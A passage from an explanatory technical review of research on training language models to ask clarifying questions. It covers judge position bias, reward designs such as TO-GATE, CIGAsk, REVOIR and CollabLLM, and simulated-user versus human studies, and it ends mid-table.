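Dou and Liu averaged GPT-4's verdicts over both answer orders because the order affected the result. In the main table, the DPO-trained Mistral model won 74% of comparisons when its answer came first and 49% when it came second. A researcher who used only one order could report either a clear improvement or none, depending on which order they chose.

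Other judge models have the same problem to very different degrees. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three models judge 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used only 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of them. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance.

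The bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). TO-GATE's results fit this. The order of the answers changed the win rate by 21 to 25 points for the models trained with DPO alone, which improved least, and by 9 to 17 points for the others.

Averaging over both orders cancels the bias but hides how many verdicts depended on the order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends counting a verdict as a tie if it changes with the order of the answers. If every changed verdict favoured whichever answer came first, STaR-GATE's result on Mistral would be 66% wins, 18% losses and 16% ties, which describes the evidence better than a single figure of 73.83%.

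*DIAL* (2026) discusses another approach, adding a term for order to the Bradley–Terry model. Applied to the Mistral results, this gives about 75% for STaR-GATE, 62% for DPO alone and 84% for TO-GATE. The ranking of the methods therefore doesn't depend on how we correct for order. None of these corrections removes other biases, such as a preference for longer answers or for ones that merely sound personalised.

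### Whether the questions become more relevant

Dou and Liu say that contrast helps the model avoid irrelevant questions, but they never measure this directly. No person or model labelled the questions as relevant or irrelevant, and the paper gives no count of irrelevant questions before and after training.

The closest evidence is the log-probability of the gold response after the conversation. It was higher for TO-GATE than for either baseline in every round, though it fell in the fourth. This suggests that TO-GATE's conversations contain more information about the persona. But a model could get the same result by adding a useful question and still asking useless ones, since a useless question does no harm unless it replaces a better one.

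Dou and Liu also sorted 300 test cases by whether the questions and the answer were good or bad. TO-GATE had more cases where both were good. But they don't explain what made a set of questions "good", so this result doesn't show whether TO-GATE asks better questions either. A direct test would have people rate each question without knowing which model wrote it.

There is also reason to doubt that the method can single out irrelevant questions, because, like STaR-GATE, it gives each conversation a single score.

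TO-GATE also keeps the same kind of simulated user and model judge as STaR-GATE, so its higher win rate doesn't show that real people would prefer its questions or answers. It may make one of STaR-GATE's problems worse. Asking Zara which job she is applying for is sensible, but her gold response doesn't depend on the reply, so a conversation spent on that question may score lowest of the ten. TO-GATE would then train the model not to ask the question, whereas STaR-GATE would only discard the conversation.

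## Learning whether to ask at all

STaR-GATE, Alexpaca and TO-GATE train a model only on conversations in which it has to ask something, so it can't learn when a question would waste the user's time.

The habit can hurt accuracy. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, tested a STaR-GATE model on maths problems that a simulated user had made vague, with at most five turns per problem. It took 4.2 turns on average and solved 1.8% of the problems, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model solved 21.3%. The comparison is harsh on STaR-GATE, because Andukuri and colleagues built it for everyday requests and always set the number of questions themselves.

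A model can learn when to ask only if training compares asking with answering directly on the same request.

### Letting simulated users decide which reply is better

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) makes this comparison with several simulated users who type the same question but mean different things by it. The questions are short factual ones from Google searches, and many have more than one acceptable answer. For each acceptable answer, there is a simulated user who expects it.

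One question in the data is "where were the olympic games held in greece". The user expects "Olympia" if they mean the ancient Games and "Athens" if they mean the modern ones.

1. The researchers collect seven possible first replies from their models: six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question. If the model asks whether they mean the ancient or the modern Games, one says ancient and the other modern.
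3. The model answers each user separately, after reading that user's reply.
4. The score of a first reply is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected.

The scores might come out like this (the last question and the outcomes are invented):

| First reply | User expecting Olympia | User expecting Athens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Athens" | Wrong | Right | 0.5 |
| "The ancient or the modern Games?" | Right | Right | 1 |
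| "The summer or the winter Games?" | Wrong | Right | 0.5 |

The question about ancient and modern Games scores higher than the direct answer. The question about summer and winter only ties with it, and the direct answer is preferred in a tie. DPO, which TO-GATE also uses, then trains the model on these pairs. If a request has just one reading and the model can answer it correctly, no question can score higher than the direct answer. But the tie rule is the only thing that discourages asking, so a question is preferred even when it improves the score only slightly.

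The labels also depend on how well the model can use a reply. If the model answered "Athens" to both users even after they said which Games they meant, the good question would score 0.5 and lose.

Zhang and colleagues tested three small models from 2023 and 2024 on 1,960 questions. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely the answers users received matched the answers they expected.

| Version | Model turns | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
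|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, ordinary reward model ranks the questions | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, likelihood of the expected answers ranks them | 2 | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, simulated users' final answers rank them | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, simulated users' final answers rank the replies | about 1.6 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

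Simulating the later turns did four to six points better than the ordinary reward model, which had learned from ratings of single replies. It also did better than ranking by likelihood, which is similar to STaR-GATE's scoring, though the difference was tiny on Llama 3.

The model that chooses whether to ask did much worse than the one that always asks, probably because asking helped in this test even when there was nothing to clarify. On questions with a single answer, asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3. Part of this increase probably comes from the simulated user, which knows the expected answer when it replies. Zhang and colleagues discard replies that contain the answer, but a reply can still hint at it. A person who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, so a real user's reply would help less.

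The model also showed little skill in choosing when to ask. The Llama 2 version asked a question 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for asking equally often but at random. Its choices matched human labels of which questions are ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. A separate classifier trained on those labels matched 59.0% of them, but using its choices gave a slightly lower score of 23.9. The labels can be odd. For example, annotators marked a question about when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb as ambiguous because the answer could be "29 August 1949" or "7:00 a.m."

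Action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), which Maximillian Chen, Ruoxi Sun and colleagues presented in *Learning to Clarify* (2025), uses training data labelled from the start with the right move, either asking or answering. Each DPO pair contrasts a reply that makes the right move with one that makes the wrong move. During training, ACT adds the model's own attempts to the pairs and continues the conversation with a simulated user to check whether a promising first move leads to a correct answer.

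### Giving each question a price

Both methods treat a given request as either deserving a question or not, whoever makes it. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that whether to ask depends on the situation. Someone who is driving can't read a long answer that covers every possibility, and someone in a hurry may prefer a guess to a question.

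Their model can guess, list answers to several readings of the request, or ask. The prompt states the price of each option in numbers, and the reward for a conversation is

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \cdot n_{\text{questions}} - \beta \cdot n_{\text{words}}$$

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100, α is the price of a question and β the price of each word in the final answer. This is close to the value of information minus its cost, except that the model has to learn from experience how much a question is likely to help.

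Results on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, show how the penalty for asking a clarifying question should affect whether the model asks one. On ambiguous questions, the untrained model scored 52.3 when it answered directly and 62.7 when it was forced to ask first. If we ignore the length of the answers, this gain of about ten points makes asking worthwhile at a penalty of 0 or 2 but not at 20 (the three penalties used in training). On clear questions, asking first lowered the score from 71.5 to 68.9, so it wasn't worthwhile even with no penalty.

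The training method is a form of expert iteration, like STaR-GATE. Gemma 2 9B plays both the user and the assistant in 192 conversations about each request, with randomly chosen penalties for asking a question. A correct guess earns full marks, while a correct answer after a question earns full marks minus the penalty. The researchers work out which course of action has the highest average reward over many conversations and all readings of the request, then fine-tune the assistant on the best conversations that followed it. STaR-GATE keeps the conversation with the highest reward, but doing that here would select lucky guesses too often.

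The trained model scored 65.7 on ambiguous PACIFIC questions and 79.5 on clear ones, higher than every prompted version. It asked about 43% of the ambiguous questions and 21% of the clear ones. These rates are averages over all the penalties for asking, so the model didn't necessarily overlook the ambiguity in the other 57% of ambiguous cases. The model asked less as the penalty rose, and it also adjusted sensibly to penalties not used in training.

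Prompting alone didn't make the model ask less often when the penalty for asking was higher. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous trivia questions, the untrained model asked for clarification more often as the penalty rose. When it first reasoned step by step about the penalty, the size of the penalty made no difference to how often it asked.

The remaining difficulty is knowing how many points of accuracy a question must add for a user to find it worth answering, since users don't specify this. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring it from feedback or past behaviour, but leave this to later work.

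### CIGAsk: separate rewards for when to ask and what to ask

CIGAsk, which Li and colleagues released in September 2026, combines three rewards. The first scores the final answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct answer. The second scores each question by the information it brings out, and the third adds a bonus or penalty to the whole conversation for the decision to ask.

The reward for information is the comparison with and without the user's reply, which Li and colleagues call counterfactual information gain:

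$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_{\le t}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_{\le t} \setminus u_t)$$

Here *y\** is the correct answer, *h*<sub>≤t</sub> is the conversation through the user's reply *uₜ*, and *h*<sub>≤t</sub> \ *uₜ* is that conversation with the reply blanked out. *P*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that the fixed scorer assigns. Both versions include the question, so the question earns credit only for what the user said in reply. The researchers limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3.

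In one example, a user asks for the operating loss carryforward in a table that covers 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asks for more context, the user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong total. The CIGAsk model asks which period the user means, learns that it is the end of 2019, and answers correctly. Suppose the user's answer raised the probability of the correct total from 0.2 to 0.8. The gain would be log 4, or about 1.39, and the reward for the question would be 0.42. If the user only repeated the request, the reward would be close to zero.

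Information gain can only score questions the model asks, so the second part of the reward uses the dataset's labels of which requests are ambiguous. The model earns 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the request is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and earns nothing extra for answering directly.

CIGAsk learns from these rewards through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The model makes several attempts at the same request, five in this case, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

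$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Many older methods train a second network to predict the reward, but GRPO uses the group's average instead. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

Take five invented attempts at an ambiguous request, leaving out the information gain:

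| Attempts | Final answer | Bonus | Reward | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ask and answer correctly | 1 | +0.3 | 1.3 | +1.12 |
| One asks but answers mostly wrongly | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two guess wrongly | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.12 |

Training pushes the model towards the two attempts in which it asked and succeeded, and away from the two in which it guessed. The model also receives the reward for information at the question itself, so a good question can earn credit even if the answer that follows is poor.

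If all five attempts guessed wrong, every *A* would be 0 and the model would learn nothing about asking. CIGAsk therefore starts from a model fine-tuned on about 1,300 example conversations. Even that model never asked a question in the tests, so the first useful questions presumably came from random variation between attempts.

### How well CIGAsk chooses

Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,952 PACIFIC questions, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. They gave it the user's intended meaning and instructed it to give no figures, answer only the point in question and push back on vague questions. These instructions make hints about the answer less likely than in Zhang and colleagues' test.

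| Model | Answer score | Asks about ambiguous requests | Asks about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, prompted to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned on examples only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk, Qwen 3B | 0.673 | 54% | 18% |
| CIGAsk, Qwen 7B | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk, Qwen 7B, no bonus for the decision | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk, Qwen 7B, no information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
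| CIGAsk, Gemma 2 9B | 0.774 | 81% | 3% |

The researchers measure selectivity by how much more often a model asks when the request is unclear than when it is clear. The gap is 61 points for the 7B Qwen model and 36 for the 3B one. It is negative for the prompted model, which asked more often when the request was clear.

A large gap can still leave users with many needless questions. About 16% of PACIFIC requests are ambiguous. At that proportion, roughly 61% of the 7B Qwen model's questions would go to people whose request was already clear, compared with about 17% for the Gemma version.

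Without the bonus, the model asked about only 17% of the ambiguous requests. The model therefore learned when to ask mostly from human labels, which ordinary conversations don't have. Li and colleagues suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's sampled answers disagree, but they haven't tested this.

They also report that CIGAsk beats Berant and colleagues' model on the same Gemma base, by 0.774 to 0.726. This comparison is misleading because the 0.726 comes from a test where half the requests were ambiguous, and clear requests are easier. Reweighting Berant and colleagues' results to 16% ambiguous requests raises their score to about 0.773. That score also includes conversations in which asking questions carried a high penalty, so the two methods look about equally accurate.

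All of CIGAsk's results come from single training runs. The answer score was 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1 instead of 0.3, and 0.703 with a bonus of 0.5, both lower than the 0.736 with no bonus. There is no obvious reason for a small bonus to lower the score, so runs may differ by several points through chance alone.

The model trained on PACIFIC asked for clarification on only 5.6% of questions from one general trivia set and 9.4% from another, NQ Open. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of restraint. But Zhang and colleagues report that annotators found about 56% of NQ Open questions ambiguous, so the model may be asking too rarely. When a user wanted to know who won the best director Oscar "this month", it sensibly asked which year they meant.

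### When the simulated user gives the wrong reply

Counterfactual information gain depends on the simulated user's replies matching the hidden intent. If the user means 2018 but the simulated reply is 2019, the correct answer becomes less likely and a good question is penalized. To see how much this matters, Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulator with two smaller Qwen models. They also checked by hand whether each model's replies matched the hidden intent in eight ambiguous cases.

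| Simulated user | Replies that fitted the intent | Answer score | Asks about ambiguous requests | Selectivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | not checked | 0.795 | 87% | 61 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 of 8 | 0.783 | 86% | 64 points |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1 of 8 | 0.677 | 46% | 33 points |

In one case, the user meant 2017 to 2018, but the 3B model replied "2018; 2019". In another, the user meant selling and administrative expenses, but it named research and development. Eight is a small number of cases, but a difference between eight and one is unlikely to be due to chance.

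With the unreliable simulator, the assistant asked questions about roughly half as many of the ambiguous requests, which makes sense if its questions had often led to wrong information. The paper doesn't say whether the 3B model also played the user in the final test. If it did, some of the fall in the answer score came from wrong replies during the test rather than from worse training. Either way, the 7B simulator did nearly as well as GPT-4o, so the model playing the user doesn't have to be particularly large, as long as it can stick to a simple fact it has been given.

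### Paying for questions without labels

Chen and colleagues also train with GRPO and a simulated user, but their reward needs no ambiguity labels. Their model, a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, can pause its reasoning to ask a question. It first learns the format from examples in which GPT-4o-mini inserted questions where the reasoning model's next-word predictions were least certain.

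A wrong final answer then earns nothing. A correct one earns a base score *S*, and if the model asked *n* questions on the way, it earns an extra

$$S \cdot \frac{N_{\max} - n}{N_{\max} - 1} \cdot H$$

where *H* is a judge model's rating of how helpful the questions were, from 0 to 1. With a limit of five, the fraction is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for three and 0 for five.

On vague maths problems, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 32.7%, and the model used 1.8 turns on average. Both parts of the extra reward, helpfulness and brevity, mattered. When the researchers rewarded only helpfulness, the model used more turns (2.63), and when they rewarded only brevity, accuracy was lower (25.1%).

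The formula for this reward doesn't support Chen and colleagues' claim that it teaches the model to answer clear requests directly. A correct answer without a question earns *S*, while a correct answer after one question earns *S* plus something that is never negative. The judge can withhold the extra reward for a needless question but can't deduct anything, so asking never lowers the reward if the model would get the answer right either way.

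The tests on Abg-CoQA, a set of reading questions labelled as ambiguous or clear, fit this interpretation. The trained model asked for clarification on 49% of the ambiguous questions but also on 29% of the clear ones. GPT-4o did so on 15% and 4%. Chen and colleagues report that their model chose correctly whether to ask 60.0% of the time and GPT-4o 55.5%, but those figures weight ambiguous and clear questions equally. Li and colleagues put the share of ambiguous questions in this dataset at 22%. With that mix, GPT-4o would choose correctly 78% of the time and the trained model 66%. The trained model could still be more helpful if failing to ask when clarification is needed does much more harm than asking when it isn't.

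In a blinded study, eight members of the research group preferred the trained model in 52% of comparisons and the original reasoning model in 20%. Every problem in the study had a missing premise, so the results don't show whether people would mind the extra questions on clear problems.

*SpeakRL* (2025), another reinforcement learning method, rewards the model for asking a suitable clarifying question when a task-oriented dialogue needs one, whereas Chen and colleagues reward a question only if the final answer is correct.

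### Working out a question's value at the time of use

Another option is to skip training and estimate a question's value during the conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called REVOIR. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes.

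1. A language model lists five things the user might mean, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake, and scores how well each fits the conversation so far.
2. It drafts an answer and rates how well that answer would serve each of the five possible users.
3. It proposes five questions. For each one, it imagines how each possible user would reply, drafts a new answer after that reply and rates it.
4. It asks the best question if the expected improvement is greater than the cost. Otherwise it gives its answer.

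Messages carry no penalty up to a word limit that the user sets, and the penalty grows steadily beyond it. The method can also account for users who correct a wrong answer without being asked. With these users, answering is itself a useful way to learn what they meant.

The main test used ambiguous trivia questions, a simulated user and a judge model that scored the answers from 0 to 1. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B when its first answer was final:

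| Method | Questions asked | Answer score | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0 | 0.495 | not reported |
| Prompted to reason, then ask or answer | 3.80 | 0.541 | 2,600 |
| REVOIR, tightest word limits | 1.94 | 0.537 | 10,600 |
| REVOIR, loosest word limits | 5.57 | 0.553 | 21,500 |
| Majority vote over 20 prompted attempts | 5.63 | 0.564 | 73,900 |

With tight limits, REVOIR matched the prompted model's answers while asking half as many questions, but it processed four times as much text. Loosening the limits nearly tripled the number of questions and improved the score by less than two points out of 100. So the method mainly saves the user's effort, but needs extra computation on every request. CIGAsk does most of its computation up front, in about 22 hours of training on eight high-end processors.

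The saving was larger when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR then needed 2.2 questions and corrections in total, compared with 5.1 for the prompted model, and scored about the same. Real users might correct it less often, since people who reviewed 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected would have accepted 10.

The method also worked when the simulated user gave replies like "I don't remember exactly" to a fifth of the questions, though the method's model of the user didn't account for such replies.

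When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini more time to think, it asked fewer questions. They suggest that it used the extra time to compose its answer instead of considering what information was missing.

In a second test, a simulated household robot cooked meals for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of people it had no examples of, while a model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. The fine-tuned model's training did not penalize questions, so it was not trained to ask sparingly. On the trivia questions, a model fine-tuned in a similar way scored only about 0.45, below the score for answering directly, so it was a weak baseline. Nobody has yet compared REVOIR with CIGAsk or with Berant and colleagues' model, which learned when not to ask.

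In the trivia test, when Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered directly after some reasoning, it outscored every method that asked questions. For the Santa question, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. The judge didn't penalise length, so the model could cover every reading without losing points. Berant and colleagues' reward would have penalised each extra word, and the list might have scored lower than a short question.

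## Questioners trained on simulated users and tested with people

In almost all the experiments so far, a language model played the user in both training and testing. A Questioner could do well in such a test by learning what works on one simulator, so having people answer its questions is a stronger test. UserRL is a 2025 system that trains assistants on simulated users in settings such as travel planning and puzzles. Its developers tested it with only five people, according to Pranav M R and colleagues, who add that the simplified protocol was vulnerable to data leakage.

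Their own study, from October 2026, is much larger. They trained a model to ask about details missing from requests for pictures, then had 76 people use it. They preregistered the study, meaning they filed their plan before collecting the data.

### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

The training material came from DOCCI, a set of photographs with long descriptions written by people. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, split each description into details, such as "The caution sign is weathered." For each detail, it also wrote a yes-or-no check ("Is the caution sign weathered?") and estimated from 0 to 1 how much the detail mattered to the picture. The researchers kept 479 descriptions with at least 20 details. They used 290 for training, 111 to choose between saved versions of the questioner and 78 for the final test.

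They then hid between 1 and 15 details of each description, choosing important ones more often, and had Gemini write a short request from the rest. One request is for a photo looking up at a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It omits eight details, including the black horse and buggy on the sign. This extends Alexpaca's method, which deletes one fact, to requests that can lack several details, and the Questioner isn't told how many are missing.

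The Questioner is Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It sees only the request, asks one question at a time, and finally writes a description for an image generator. Gemini plays the user. It sees the full description and follows strict rules:

- It answers only what the Questioner asked, in one or two short sentences.
- If a question covers several specific things, it answers only the most relevant one.
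- If a question is completely open-ended, it replies "Ask me about one specific thing."
- If the full description doesn't contain the answer, it says it has no preference.

These rules are much stricter than those for STaR-GATE's Roleplayer.

After the conversation, Gemini runs the check for every hidden detail on the Questioner's final description. The reward, called recovered utility, is the share of hidden details that pass:

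$$u_{\text{rec}}(y) = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} w_i\, \chi_i(y)}{\sum_{i \in H} w_i}$$

Here *y* is the final description, *H* is the set of hidden details and *wᵢ* is the weight of detail *i*. The check *χᵢ(y)* is 1 if the description contains detail *i* and 0 otherwise. The researchers gave every detail the same weight in training. Weighting by importance hardly changed the scores in the final test.

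Suppose the Questioner asks about the caution sign and the user stops answering after four questions (the conversation is invented, but the hidden details are real):

| Question | Simulated user's reply | Hidden details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| What does the sign show? | A black horse and buggy, facing right. | 2 |
| What condition is the sign in? | It's weathered. | 1 |
| What's behind the sign? | A blue sky. | 1 |
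| What colour are the birds? | I have no preference. | 0 |

The Questioner then writes its description and adds a tree because outdoor photos often have one. The real photo has a tree, so five of the eight details pass and the reward is 0.625. With the importance weights, it would be 3.4/5.4, or 0.63.

The tree is a lucky guess, and training shouldn't reward the questions for it. As in CIGAsk, the researchers compare each attempt with the average of 32 attempts at the same request. If nearly all 32 descriptions include a tree, the tree raises the average as much as it raises any one attempt's score, so it gives no advantage. The remaining advantage roughly measures the value of the questions, as in the formula for the value of information. Because the reward comes only at the end, a question that recovers nothing itself can still earn credit by leading to a better one.

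### What the model learned in simulation

The researchers trained one version with a patient user who answered every question, and another with an impatient user who could stop at any point and answered about two-thirds of the questions on average. During training, both had to keep going until they had asked one question per hidden detail or the user stopped.

In the test, the researchers also tried forbidding questions and letting the model decide when to stop. These are the shares of hidden details recovered:

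| Questioner | No questions | One question per hidden detail, patient user | Same, impatient user | Free to stop, patient user | Free to stop, impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15% | 28% | 28% | 12% | 13% |
| Trained on patient user | 14% | 78% | 69% | 70% | 62% |
| Trained on impatient user | 18% | 76% | 66% | 63% | 58% |

With a patient user and a fixed number of questions, training raised recovery from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the version trained on the patient user did no better than the untrained model. The untrained model recovered as much from the impatient user as from the patient one, which suggests that its later questions brought out almost nothing.

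Training on the impatient user was meant to teach the model to ask the most valuable questions first, but it brought no clear benefit, even when the test user was also impatient. One likely reason is that the reward counted every detail equally, so asking about the horse and buggy before the position of the birds did not increase it.

The trained models asked too few questions when they could choose when to stop. With a patient user, the version trained on the patient user asked on average 1.9 fewer questions than there were hidden details, and the other version asked 4.8 fewer. Neither had practised deciding when to stop, because training fixed the number of questions.

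When the number of questions was fixed, training also lengthened the average question by 22 to 37 words and the average reply by 7 to 10 words. Controlling for the length of questions, replies and final descriptions reduces the trained model's advantage with a patient user from 50.6 percentage points to about 28. This probably overcorrects, since a good question should draw a fuller reply, but it shows that part of the advantage comes from getting the user to say more per turn.

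An audit of 667 replies to the version trained on the patient user supports the same conclusion. Under the rules, the user was meant to reveal one hidden detail per reply, but 31% of replies contained two or more. The model had asked for 18% of the revealed details specifically and for 81% only by topic, for instance by asking what was in the background. The user volunteered the other 1%. Pranav M R and colleagues conclude that the model gets its score largely by asking, which seems fair. But it had also learned that broad questions work as long as they name a topic, which avoids the "Ask me about one specific thing" reply. Gemini did the audit, played the user and judged the descriptions, so the audit isn't fully independent.

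### The study with 76 people

The researchers recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each round, participants saw a target photograph and wrote a prompt for a picture as close to it as possible. The model then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and participants could stop whenever they liked. They saw the resulting picture only after the questions ended. Participants were paid $12 an hour, plus a $2 bonus. They were told the bonus depended on how well their pictures matched the targets, but everyone received it.

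Each person played six rounds with a different photograph each time, three with the untrained model and three with the version trained on the patient user, in random order. Both models had to ask a question at every turn, so the test compares trained with untrained questioning, as STaR-GATE's main test does. It does not compare asking questions with answering directly.

The preregistered plan set a 30-minute threshold for excluding participants, evidently a minimum, since the median session lasted 52.9 minutes. After the study, the researchers lowered it to 25 minutes because they had overestimated how long the task would take. They analysed 76 of 79 participants and say the change affected three people, but it is unclear from their wording whether those three are among the 76. The three would account for at most 18 of the 456 rounds, so they are unlikely to change the main results.

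To measure how well two pictures match, the researchers used a model that turns each picture into a list of numbers, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The same model can also compare texts, or a text with a picture. The gains below show how much closer the final result was to the target than the participant's first prompt, or a picture made from that prompt:

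| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, final picture against target photo | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Gain, final description against full description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain, final picture against full description | 0.0111 | 0.0251 |
| Gain, final description against target photo | −0.020 | −0.010 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
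| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Tokens written by the model | 5,563 | 2,698 |

The trained model did better on all four measures of similarity, and participants answered about two fewer questions per round with it. After adjustment for the photograph and the number of questions, its advantage was 0.0141 for pictures (95% confidence interval 0.0045 to 0.0237) and 0.0337 for descriptions (0.0159 to 0.0515). The advantage was clear on all four measures in rounds with three to five answers, but wasn't significant on any of them in rounds with none or one, as we'd expect if the questions produced it.

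The adjusted advantage in pictures is nearly twice the simple difference of 0.0075. It estimates the advantage if people answered the same number of questions with both models, but in practice they stopped sooner with the trained one. People who stop early may also differ from those who continue, so the simple difference is the safer measure of what users gained.

That gain is small, about 0.18 standard deviations. Which model the participant used explains under 1% of the variation in how much the pictures improved. If the improvements are roughly normally distributed, a random round with the trained model would show more improvement than one with the untrained model about 55% of the time. Nobody asked participants whether their pictures were better, so we don't know whether they would have noticed.

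The advantage was also much larger in simulation, at 0.050 for pictures and 0.157 for descriptions with the patient user. Even the adjusted figures from the human study are only about a quarter and a fifth as large. Such a difference between a system's performance with simulated users and with people is called a sim-to-real gap. Part of the reason may be that people left less out of their first prompts. The simulated requests lacked eight or nine details on average, and the simulated user answered a question about each. People wrote first prompts with a median length of 74 words and typically answered three questions.

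### Whether people had less to do

Rounds with the trained model were about a minute and a half shorter on average, but they took the same time, give or take a minute, when the number of questions was held equal. The time saved therefore came from people stopping after fewer questions. The trained model's questions were 21 words longer, and people's answers were 17 words longer.

Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough, and they propose building this habit into future simulators. Their simulated impatient user stopped at random, regardless of what it had communicated. Another possible explanation is that the longer questions were more tiring. The researchers recorded words and seconds but not effort, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

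Less waiting may also have offset some of the extra reading time. The trained model wrote far fewer reasoning tokens before each question, which roughly halved the total tokens per round. This should make it cheaper to run too, though the study did not measure cost.

The untrained model asked many yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sun was directly above the main boat, while the trained one favoured a formula like "What specific elements should be included". Participants gave the trained model fuller answers with fewer guesses. Replies to the untrained model included "Im not sure but maybe the left".

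Such broad questions suit someone who is looking at the finished picture, because they can describe the background. Someone who hasn't imagined the background would have to invent one, and might find it easier to choose between two options. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed target is a limitation, since real users often have vague or changing wishes and want the assistant to make some decisions itself. They also tested only one model on one kind of task.

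### CollabLLM: rewarding replies for how the conversation turns out

Writing is closer to the usual situation, because the user rarely has a finished text to copy. For *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to collaborate on documents, code and maths problems, then had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant. Their model can ask a question, but it can also draft, suggest or answer, and training rewards whichever reply leads to the best conversation.

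The reward for a reply *m* is the average score of the conversations that might follow it:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_f\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right]$$

where *h* is the conversation so far, *g* the user's goal and *f* the turns still to come. The researchers estimate this by simulating up to two further turns, three times for each reply. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees the goal, such as a finished article, and has instructions to start with vague requests, save effort and sometimes make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also simulated later turns, but they scored only whether the final answer was right. CollabLLM's score for a whole conversation has three parts:

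$$R^* \approx S - \min(\lambda n, 1) + E$$

*S* measures success at the task, for example how closely a document matches the goal article. The middle term penalizes the number of tokens *n* that the user has to read and write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. *E* is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the assistant was.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes one that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. CollabLLM first asks which settings the user wants. A judge that scores only the immediate reply rates the code higher because it looks complete. When the simulation includes two more turns, the question scores much higher because it leads to correct code.

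The best version of CollabLLM used DPO on pairs of replies ranked by this reward. The overlap between its documents and the goal articles rose from 32.2% to 36.8%, the assistant's text per conversation fell from 2,490 to 2,000 tokens, and the engagement rating doubled from 0.46 to 0.92.

Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 for documents. Putting the test results into the formula with that value gives a gain of about 0.05 from the task, 0.05 from the shorter text and 0.46 from engagement, so the engagement rating accounts for over 80% of the improvement. The scoring instructions give top marks to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so a model can raise the engagement part of its reward by asking even when the answer doesn't improve the document.

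The model seems to ask too readily. On Abg-CoQA, a set of reading questions it hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions but on 28% of the clear ones. These rates are close to those of Chen and colleagues' model, whose reward also didn't penalise questions enough.

### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $10 per conversation. Each person wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They chose a topic, noted some rough ideas and exchanged at least eight messages with an assistant. The assistant was CollabLLM, the untrained Llama model, or the same untrained model prompted to ask clarifying questions. Participants didn't know which one they had. They rated the interaction every three turns and the finished document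 at the end, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Share of participants | Untrained model | CollabLLM |
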